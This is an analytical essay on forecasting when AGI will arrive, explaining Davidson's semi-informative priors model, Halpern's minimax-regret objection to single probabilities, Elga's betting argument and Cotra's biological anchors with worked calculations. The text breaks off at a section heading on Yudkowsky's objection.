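- The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to that starting estimate. A smaller *v* means that failures lower it faster.
- The start date is when trials begin to count.
- The definition of a trial could be a calendar year or a certain amount of research or computing power.

The formula for the next trial follows from the imaginary record. Suppose the record begins with *v* successes and *b* failures. The first-trial probability is the share of successes, so *v*/(*v* + *b*) = 1/*N*, and the record contains *vN* trials in total. After *n* real failures, the share of successes is *v*/(*vN* + *n*). Dividing the top and bottom by *v* gives

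chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

Davidson's central values are *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, with trials of one year starting in 1956. The chance of AGI was 1/300 in the first year and had fallen to 1/364 after 64 failures. The chance of 16 further failures is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. When *v* is 1, *N* also has a simple interpretation, because there is a 50% chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials. A person who chose *N* = 300 in 1956 thought that AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years.

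The formula adds the failures, *n*/*v*, to the initial difficulty, *N*. Failures therefore lower the estimate far more for someone who expected quick success than for someone who didn't. With one virtual success, 64 failures reduce an annual chance of 1/2 to 1/66, but a chance of 1/1000 only to 1/1064.

Davidson chooses *v* by asking how much a given number of failures should lower the estimated annual chance of success. Suppose that estimate starts at 1/100 and 100 years of failure follow. With *v* = 10 it falls only to 1/110, which he thinks is too small a drop, since a constant chance of 1/100 would produce 100 straight failures only 37% of the time. With *v* = 0.1 it falls to 1/1100, which he thinks is too large a drop. He prefers values between 0.5, which gives 1/300, and 1, which gives 1/200. For *N* = 300, choosing 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

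The start date makes a similarly small difference if the forecaster chooses it sensibly. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people were already trying to automate their work, would add almost 7,000 failures and reduce the forecast to about 0.2% if every year counted equally. But a year in the Bronze Age contained much less technological progress than a year in the 1960s. When Davidson weights each year by an estimate of its technological progress, all the years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, and the forecast is 3.1%. Starting in 2000, roughly when a very large project could first afford a computer as powerful as a brain, gives 4.8%.

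Dividing time more finely no longer changes the result, because the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to keep the median at 299 years. With monthly trials, this requires an *N* of 3,589. There were 768 failed months by 2020, and another 192 would follow by 2036. The chance of success in those 192 months is again 4.2%.

### Choosing a first-trial probability

The choice of *N* matters most. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, while 1/100 gives 8.9%, 1/1000 gives 1.5% and 1/3000 gives 0.5%. Davidson uses four reference classes to narrow the choice:

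| Reference class | What it suggests for the first-trial probability | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most informative |
| Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or possibly 1/300 | Weakly informative |
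| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

He explains the first class in a supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, which lists successes of modern science and engineering. For example, physicists knew nothing of the strong nuclear force in 1930, but the atomic bomb existed by 1945. Biologists did not know in 1927 that DNA carried genetic information, but by 1957 they understood how it directs the making of proteins. The successes on the list took 78 years on average. If AGI were a typical member of this class, its first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50.

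Davidson adjusts this downwards for several reasons. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, and it may need many separate breakthroughs. Researchers exploring a new area may also succeed more often than researchers pursuing a goal they set in advance. Davidson also chose the examples because they had succeeded, and for this alone he divides his estimate by three. He settles on 1/300, which means a 25% chance of AGI in the first 100 years of trying. He says this feels "roughly right".

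The list's dates are also somewhat arbitrary. It counts solar power from the first panel in 1881 to 2017, when panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, but one could equally say that inventors achieved solar power in 1881. It counts aviation from 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969, but Newcomb would have objected that people had wanted to fly for thousands of years before 1900. Different choices could easily halve or double the average.

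The other classes mostly limit how high the estimate can go. If scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies, and a forecaster expects fewer than one success every 20 years, none of the ten can have a very high chance of success in a given year. For the class of technologies that transform work and society, Davidson assumes two past examples and a higher chance of another in years of faster technological progress. He admits that AGI may have no real precedent, in which case this class provides little evidence. The data are best for mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year, but nobody has shown that building AGI resembles proving a theorem.

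Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and thinks people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. He prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the report, likewise points out that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result.

A fairer test would start with goals that people announced before anyone knew the outcomes. Davidson suggests collecting predictions made between 1850 and 1920 about technologies that seemed wildly ambitious, and counting how many came true. He also suggests checking whether his method would have given accurate probabilities for the inventions that people in 1920 expected to matter. He left both as future work, so the most important number in the model is still largely based on judgment.

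### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, counting each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one trial. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI requires, and because each extra researcher tends to add less than the one before.

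AI research grew by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, while American research as a whole grew by about 4.3%. A year of AI research therefore contained about as many 1% increases as two and a half years in a typical field. Multiplying by 2.5 turns the 64 past years into 160 failures and the 16 future years into 40 new chances. With *N* = 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is then

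40 / (300 + 160 + 40 − 1)

which is 8%, almost twice the figure for calendar years. Faster growth means more failures in the past, but it also means more chances in the future, and with *N* this large the extra chances matter more.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To compare computing power with research, he uses OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given performance on ImageNet, an image collection, 44-fold in seven years. That is between five and six halvings. If AI research grew by 11% a year, the total roughly doubled in that time. He therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. He also assumes that the price of computing will fall 100-fold by 2036, and considers spending of either $100 million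 or $100 billion on the largest system. These assumptions give a probability of about 10%.

Davidson then draws some comparisons with biology, which he admits depart from the spirit of the project. In one, he supposes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a single system uses as much computation as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations. He starts counting trials only at 10²¹ operations, enough to run a program comparable to a brain for two weeks. GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, had used only about 300 times that much, so few failures count against AGI. Including these comparisons raises the estimate he bases on computing power to 15%.

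| A trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power for the largest system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The rows differ mainly because their inputs are growing at different rates. If growth slowed sharply after 2036, the chance of AGI in later years would fall.

### Combining rival models

Someone who is unsure which version to use can give each a weight, and these weights form a hyperprior. The weights should change as evidence comes in. Because AGI did not arrive by 2020, a version that gave a high probability to AGI by then should lose weight relative to one that gave it a low probability.

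Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chances of 64 failures are then 12%, 61% and 94%, respectively. Multiplying each chance by its starting weight of one third, and dividing by the total, gives new weights of 7%, 36% and 56%. With these weights, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the forecaster had left the weights equal.

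Davidson shows that keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions. Suppose Alex has two theories about a button: either it has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press, or it never makes one. He gives each theory a weight of 50% and never changes it, so he must think there is at least a 50% chance that the button will stay silent for ever. But he also gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, even after earlier silence, so he thinks the chance of silence for three presses is 0.75³, or 42%. The button can't be more likely to stay silent for ever than for three presses. Alex should have become more confident that the button never makes a sound after the first silent press.

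For his central estimate, Davidson starts with a weight of 30% on each definition of a trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. After updating on the failures before 2020, he gets about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For his low estimate, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignores computing power and puts 20% on AGI being impossible, and gets 1% by 2036. For his high estimate, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100 and puts most of the weight on late start dates, and gets 18% by 2036 and 35% by 2100.

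### The chance that AGI is impossible

Without a separate weight on impossibility, the model makes AGI certain to arrive eventually if people keep trying. Laplace's rule has the same feature because it spreads probability evenly over every value of *p* from 0 to 1. The single value *p* = 0 therefore gets no probability, and no number of failures can change that. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of someone who starts with an even spread over the proportion of ravens that are black. After seeing a million ravens, all black, that person is still certain that some raven isn't black. The solution is to give the exact claim, "all ravens are black" or "AGI is impossible", a prior probability above zero.

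Davidson tries a weight of 20%. If AGI is impossible, 64 failures are certain. If it is possible, and there is one virtual success, the chance of 64 failures is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 63). For *N* = 300 this is 299/363, or 82%. Bayes' rule then gives the new weight on impossibility:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 23%

For *N* = 10, the chance of 64 failures is only 9/73, or 12%, and the new weight is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12) = 67%

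The table shows how the results change with the first-trial probability.

| First-trial probability | Chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible | Weight on "impossible" after them | AGI by 2036, starting from 0% "impossible" | AGI by 2036, starting from 20% "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
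| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 23% | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

In the last column, the forecast rises and then falls. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be very easy should now be more pessimistic than someone who thought it would be fairly hard, because if AGI were both possible and very easy, it would probably have been built by now. Under Laplace's rule, where *N* is 2, the probability that AGI is impossible reaches 94%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 1%.

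Past failure, like failed searches for a design, is therefore strong evidence that AGI is impossible only for people who would have expected success by now. Someone who thinks AGI is one of the hardest projects ever attempted can't also treat the failures as strong evidence of impossibility. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% on this kind of evidence must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. He finds the large update for *N* = 10 implausible and treats it as a reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

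The 67% also depends on considering only two theories. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to impossibility, 40% to *N* = 10 and 40% to *N* = 300. After 64 failures, *N* = 10 drops to 9%, but most of the lost weight moves to *N* = 300, which rises to 57%, while impossibility rises only to 35%.

The weight on AGI being "impossible" in this calculation is best understood as the probability that AGI can't be built in practice. A theory on which AGI breaks a law of physics and one on which it is far too difficult for people to build both predict failure every year, so the record of failure isn't evidence for one over the other. Davidson increased this weight in his final estimate partly to allow for the chance that AGI needs so many separate breakthroughs that a century of effort would almost certainly fail.

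### Objections to the model

Joseph Halpern, who reviewed the report, objected to expressing this much uncertainty as a single probability. Other critics have doubted whether the trials make sense at all. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's explanation as reposted on the forum LessWrong, argued that there is no clear-cut first trial and that the probability of the first trial has nothing to do with the success of later ones. The commenter wrote that the prior "is not even 'semi-informative', it is useless". Research accumulates, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957, so the chance of success can't really have been the same every year.

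Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but thinks it makes little difference. A forecaster who believes that the early years were hopeless can choose a later start date. Davidson also tried versions in which researchers have to complete several independent tasks, which makes success in the first years very unlikely. When he kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at about 25%, the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones.

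His most general reply is that the trials are dispensable. With yearly trials and one virtual success, the model amounts to saying that the chance of AGI taking more than *t* years is

(*N* − 1) / (*N* − 1 + *t*)

For *N* = 300 this is 75% for 100 years, 33% for 600 and 20% for 1,200. A person can judge whether these figures are reasonable without believing that research is a series of trials. Davidson suspects that any other reasonable curve based on the same views about AGI's difficulty would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument isn't conclusive.

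This reply is fairly convincing, but it also shows how little the model adds. Anyone who decides that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years of 1956 will almost automatically get something close to 4% for 2020 to 2036. The commenter could fairly say that the 25% was a guess. Davidson would probably accept this, since he calls the inputs highly subjective, and add that most people find it easier to make a sensible guess about a century of research than about a particular 16 years.

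Another objection is that the same method could make absurd events look likely, since people have spent a long time looking for the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be very different. The search for the stone began much earlier, hardly anyone now works on it, no serious scientific field has it as a central aim, and experts think it is impossible. Most experts think AGI is feasible, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. These differences justify a lower first-trial probability for the philosopher's stone and a much higher weight on impossibility. The answer is reasonable, but it means that a forecaster who chooses bad inputs can still get a bad estimate.

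A more serious problem is that the model leaves out evidence of progress. A year in which AI systems learn to write software counts as a failure, just like a year in which nothing happens. Davidson lists this as a weakness and says that some people consider the missing evidence the most important. He left it out deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that people could agree on before arguing about how close researchers were. He would not use the method where progress is easy to measure, as with the number of transistors on a chip. He also would not use it to predict a large settlement on Mars, because there would be obvious signs long before the settlement was complete.

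In 2021 the missing evidence seemed to Davidson to count against AGI in the near future, since AI systems were still far from being able to run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research. He suggested that anyone who agreed add more years of failure to the calculation. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025 reduced his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. This adjustment can only lower the estimate, and the model has no equally simple adjustment for evidence that researchers are getting close.

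### The estimate in late 2026

Those five years have now passed. Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president have said that AGI is here. For anyone who agrees, a trial has succeeded and the model no longer applies. By Davidson's definition, AGI has not arrived, because the best models still make mistakes in routine research that a competent person would be expected to catch. With five more years of failure, the 2021 figure of 8% falls to roughly 4.6% on his central assumptions.

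Most of this fall comes from having fewer years left before the end of 2036, not from AGI looking harder. In the version with calendar years and *N* = 300, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. The chance of success in the following year will then be 1/370, hardly different from the 1/364 of 2020. But only ten years will remain instead of 16, so the forecast drops from 4.2% to 2.6%. If the six extra failures had not counted, it would still have dropped to 2.7%.

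Treating 4.6% as a current forecast would ignore nearly everything that has happened in AI since 2020. AI has gone from GPT-3 to models that help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and write working games from a single prompt. The person in isolation would have heard only that researchers and computing power had increased and that there was still no AGI. Davidson gave conducting scientific research as an example of what AI could not do in 2021. It is now a much weaker reason for doubt, but it still counts for something because models do poorly on open-ended work.

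The figure is still useful as a prior. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21, so a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21 to reach 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks AI systems as capable as today's were 80% likely to exist by now if AGI is coming by 2036, and 10% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability rises to about 28%. If the 10% were instead 40%, the ratio would be only 2 and the probability about 9%. A low prior therefore doesn't commit anyone to a low forecast, and the disagreement is mainly about how surprising today's systems would be if AGI is still far away.

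The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Davidson's 8% already includes rapid growth in research and computing power, and would have been closer to 4% without that growth. Someone who starts from his central estimate can count the abilities that AI systems have since shown as new evidence, but can count the much larger size of those systems only where growth has exceeded what he assumed.

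## Halpern's objection to using a single probability

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, reviewed Davidson's report and objected to its goal of giving a single probability of AGI by 2036. People want that probability mainly to make decisions, and Halpern argued that a good decision also depends on how much confidence the estimate warrants. He did not dispute the report's arithmetic, and he thought Davidson's figure was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, though he wouldn't bet money on it.

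### Two coins with the same probability

Suppose you know from long experience that one coin is fair, while another may favour either side by any amount. You would probably give heads a 50% chance for both, so the probability doesn't show that you know a great deal about the first coin and nothing about the second. Davidson's 8% has the same limitation. It averages several versions of his model that disagree with one another, but a forecaster who was sure that the chance was exactly 8% would report the same figure.

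A defender of single probabilities can answer that the difference between the two coins appears when new evidence arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this property as resiliency, meaning that the more evidence a probability rests on, the less one new observation changes it. Under Laplace's rule, seeing the unknown coin land heads once raises the chance of heads on the next toss to two thirds, while the chance for the fair coin stays at 50%. Davidson's number of virtual successes similarly controls how far each failure lowers the estimate. A complete set of beliefs about present and future tosses can therefore distinguish the two coins, even though the probability of heads on the first toss is 50% for both.

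But resiliency does not give anyone a reason to prefer betting on the fair coin, and many people do prefer bets with known odds. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single probability of drawing blue fits both. These people may be making a mistake, but Halpern prefers a decision rule that takes their lack of confidence in the odds into account.

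### Minimising regret

Halpern's alternative keeps the rival probabilities separate. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) represents uncertainty by a set of probability measures. Each measure assigns a probability to every possibility under consideration, as one version of Davidson's model does once someone has chosen its inputs. Each measure also has a weight between 0 and 1. At least one measure has a weight of 1, and the weights need not add up to 1.

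When evidence arrives, Halpern's method multiplies each weight by the probability that its measure gave to the evidence, then rescales all the weights so that the largest is 1. For example, if three measures have equal weights in 1956 and first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, their weights after 64 years of failure are 0.13, 0.65 and 1. Their forecasts for 2036 are 18%, 8.9% and 1.5%. Davidson's method averages these into a single probability of 5.4%, while Halpern's keeps all three with their weights.

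The rule for making decisions has four steps:

1. For each action and each way the world might turn out, calculate the regret, which is the best payoff available in that situation minus the payoff of the action.
2. For each measure, use its probabilities to calculate the action's average, or expected, regret.
3. Multiply this by the measure's weight.
4. Find the largest result for each action, and choose the action whose largest result is smallest.

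In his reply to the review, Davidson illustrated the rule with a choice about whether to invest in AI safety research.

| Action | Payoff if AGI is near | Payoff if AGI is far | Regret if near | Regret if far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

He supposed there are five equally weighted measures. On one, AGI is certainly near, and on the other four it is certainly far. Averaging them gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, so investing has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, while not investing has a payoff of 1. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore doesn't invest. But the worst regret is 1 for investing and 2 for not investing, so someone who minimises the worst regret does invest. Davidson concluded that the regret rule may favour preparing for AGI more often, because it guards against the worst case.

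The example is less persuasive than it looks. The two rules disagree only because averaging counts the four identical measures separately, while the regret rule gives the same answer however many copies there are. Someone who finds "far" four times as credible as "near" should give "near" a weight of 1/4. The worst weighted regret is then 1/4 × 2, or 0.5, for not investing and 1 for investing, so investing is also the worse choice under the regret rule. With only these two measures and two actions, the rules always agree if the probabilities are proportional to the weights.

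Maximising expected utility and minimising worst-case regret can recommend different actions when a compromise is possible. Halpern and Leung imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes and has broken either one or ten of them. Carrying on has a utility of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes has a utility of 0. Checking the box first lowers utility by 4,999, leaving 5,001 if one is broken and −4,999 if ten are. A robot that maximises expected utility should carry on if it thinks one broken cupcake is 51% likely, and go back if it thinks ten are 51% likely. The worst-case regret is 10,000 for carrying on or going back but only 4,999 for checking, so the regret rule favours checking.

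The same thing happens in Davidson's example if a funder can pay for two thirds of the research and get a proportionate result, which is 2.33 if AGI is near and 0.33 if it is far. The worst regret of this smaller programme is 0.67, lower than for investing fully or not at all, but someone who maximises expected utility would never strictly prefer it to both.

The weights also let the robot learn. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 90% if one cupcake is broken and about 35% if ten are. The weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to 0.39, the worst weighted regret of carrying on drops to about 3,900, and the robot should now carry on without checking.

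The rule is hard to defend in one respect, because adding an option can change how the others compare. Suppose the robot gains a fourth option, which pays 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and −20,000 if ten are. Before any report from the passer-by, the worst regret of checking rises to 14,999, while that of carrying on stays at 10,000. Under the rule, the robot should therefore switch from checking to carrying on, even though it doesn't take the new option. Similarly, a government's choice between two safety programmes could depend on whether anyone had proposed a third that it was never going to adopt. Under expected utility, adding an option never changes how the others compare.

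### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that sets of probabilities fail for a more basic reason. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim H, which could be that AGI will arrive by 2040:

- Bet A: lose $10 if H is true, and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: win $15 if H is true, and lose $10 if it is false.

A bookmaker offers you Bet A and then immediately offers you Bet B. You know in advance that both are coming, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake whatever you think about AGI. Someone with a single probability for H never has to refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

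Suppose your probability for H is the whole range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If you may refuse any bet whose expected value is negative somewhere in your range, you may refuse A and then refuse B. You would lose no money, but you would miss the certain $5 you could have gained by taking both.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this. You could bet according to the middle of your range, 45%, but you would be betting as precisely as someone with a single probability, which removes much of the reason for having a range. You could narrow your range to 60–80% after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet gives you no evidence about AGI. Or you could refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B. Elga objects that the consequences of Bet B are the same whether or not you were offered Bet A first. If you care only about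 those consequences, an earlier plan gives you no reason to accept a bet that you could otherwise refuse.

The best reply is that some decision rules for sets of probabilities do lead people to take both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes this about the rule of choosing the action whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Someone with a very wide range of probabilities who follows this rule and looks ahead can see that accepting A will lead them to accept B and gain a certain $5, while refusing A will lead them to refuse B and gain nothing, so they accept A. But the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

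The regret rule also passes Elga's test. With equal weights across the range, the worst expected regret is $10 for taking both bets, $15 for refusing both, and at least $20 for taking only one. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) proves that people who follow the rule will stick to their plans if they learn nothing new and keep comparing their choices with options they have already given up. This result covers Elga's bets but not most decisions about AGI, because new evidence about AGI arrives constantly. When people learn something new, the rule can lead them to reverse their plans unless their beliefs meet further conditions.

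Other philosophers answer Elga without relying on a particular rule. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions about rational choice are too strong and defend rules that permit refusing both bets. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, suggests that people can keep an imprecise belief while accepting a precise probability when they act. This compromise is attractive, but people would still need a precise probability to make decisions.

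### Sets that never learn

Someone who feels completely ignorant about whether AGI is near might include every probability from 0 to 1 in their set. Suppose they then see evidence that is 100 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far. Bayes' rule raises a probability of 1% to about 50%, and one of 0.01% to about 1%. But the set still runs from 0 to 1, because for any probability in that range, some prior leads to it. More evidence of the same kind never narrows the set. The philosopher James Joyce accepts this result. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* quotes him as writing that "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance".

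Leaving out the extreme probabilities isn't enough, as Vallinder proves for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the set contains only priors that initially give heads between 10% and 90%, and the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. One of these priors is equivalent to an imaginary record of 5,100 heads in 6,000 tosses. It starts at 85%, and the real tosses lower it only to 80%. Priors based on longer imaginary records move even less, so the set still covers everything between 10% and 90%.

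Limiting the length of the imaginary record solves the problem. If the record could contain at most 100 tosses, the range after the real tosses would be about 45% to 55%. Davidson similarly limits how strongly a prior can resist evidence when he prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Vallinder instead suggests limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to tails, but that can't be enough, because a record of any length can have the same ratio.

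But someone has to choose the limit, which leads to Vallinder's main objection. Many people adopt sets of probabilities because they don't want their beliefs to go beyond the evidence. Before they have any evidence, they must therefore include almost every probability for almost every claim, so they will have trouble learning about almost anything. They can avoid this by using judgment to choose a narrower set, but then they have less reason to criticise people who use judgment to choose a single prior.

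Halpern's weights reduce the problem without narrowing the set. After the evidence that favours "near" by 100 to 1, the measure on which AGI is certainly near keeps a weight of 1, while the measure on which it is certainly far drops to 0.01. The sceptical end of the set then has little influence on decisions.

Halpern and Leung show that, with enough observations, the weight almost certainly concentrates on the measures closest to the truth. This requires the process behind the observations to be stable, like repeated tosses of the same coin, and AI research may not be. In his review, Halpern criticised Davidson's model because the chance of success would change after each breakthrough, or if a government turned against AI research, and his own method would face the same difficulty.

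### Scenarios, triggers and explicit probabilities

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to organise scenarios. They also sort policies by how much each depends on AGI's timing. Some investments, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. For other policies, planners should decide in advance what would make them reconsider. One suggested trigger is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks.

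The right trigger depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to be capable of, even before anyone sells them, while help for workers can respond to job losses and wage changes. Sarma and colleagues advise against making any response automatic. AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically.

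Like the regret rule, this advice favors actions that turn out reasonably well in many different futures. But Sarma and colleagues also explain why the worst case shouldn't decide everything. Money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones, and badly designed regulation can protect large companies from competition. A sufficiently terrible scenario could justify almost any amount of spending. The regret rule avoids this only if the terrible scenario has a low enough weight, and choosing that weight is about as hard as choosing a probability.

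Triggers don't remove the need for probabilities either, because a trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Sarma and colleagues note that better unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to set up, so governments have to start before many jobs disappear. On the shortest timelines, many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time. Whether to begin an expensive programme now or wait for a trigger therefore depends partly on how likely the trigger is to come too late.

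Some writers on AI timelines prefer explicit, widely spread probabilities. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* focuses on when transformative AI will arrive, because many plans need to produce results before then. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *broad timelines*, Forethought's thesis is that people's probabilities should cover a wide range of dates and that their decisions should reflect this. A funder can use such a forecast to compare a project that will finish in 2030 with one that will finish in 2045. The forecast doesn't answer Halpern's objection, though, because it still gives a single probability for AGI by 2036.

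*Should you go with your best guess?* defends using a set of probability distributions, and proposes preferring one action to another only if it has higher expected utility on every distribution in the set. In Davidson's example, investing is better on one distribution and worse on the other four, so this rule favours neither action, though the funder still has to do something with the money.

People can often make a decision without settling on an exact probability. With Davidson's payoffs, investing has the higher expected utility only if the probability that AGI is near exceeds one third. If "near" means by 2036, his whole range of estimates, from 1% to 18%, is below that, so a forecaster who accepts the range can decide against investing without choosing a number within it. If investing paid 20 instead of 3 when AGI is near, the break-even probability would be 5%, which falls inside the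 range. The forecaster would then need either a more precise probability or a rule for acting without one.

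## Adding over routes and multiplying over steps

A forecaster who wants a more precise probability than a record of failures can provide has to consider how people might build AGI. Nobody knows which method will work, but there are two common ways to turn that ignorance into a number. One is to list several possible routes, weight each by how likely it is to be the right one, and add up the results:

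P(AGI by year T) = Σ P(route) × P(AGI by T, given that route)

The other is to list the things that must happen whatever the route, and multiply:

P(every step) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Both formulas are always true, but people who use them tend to get very different answers. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra added over routes and got a probability of about 47% by 2050. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied over steps and got 0.4% by 2043.

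A small example shows how adding works. Suppose a forecaster has three theories about what AGI requires, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and keeps a weight of 0.1 for the possibility that none of them is right. By some date, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving on the first theory, 50% on the second, 10% on the third and none otherwise. The forecast is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.49

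or 49%. No single theory has to be right. If the forecaster learned that the first was false and rescaled the other weights, the forecast would drop to 31%, not to zero. The weight on "none" matters too, and there is no obvious way to choose it. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3, and shrinking the others in proportion, would lower the forecast to 38%.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which later published Davidson's report. She studied transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. She divided the problem into two parts: how much computing power it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much.

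For the first part she used the brain, the one working example of general intelligence, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The answer depends on what counts as training, so she used six different answers, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives their medians and weights in a guide to the report:

| Anchor | Assumption about the computation needed | Median, in operations | Weight |
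|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Enough to train a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10³² | 65% for the three network anchors together |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, for tasks lasting from about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | (as above) |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, for tasks lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | (as above) |
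| Genome | Enough to train a system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might wait months for it. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her model. The evolution anchor is cruder, and assumes that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any one time and that each performed about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm.

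For the second part, Cotra projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years until it fell a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. Combining these trends with the anchors gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When Cotra (2020) announced the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share them widely without the context.

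### Yudkowsky's objection

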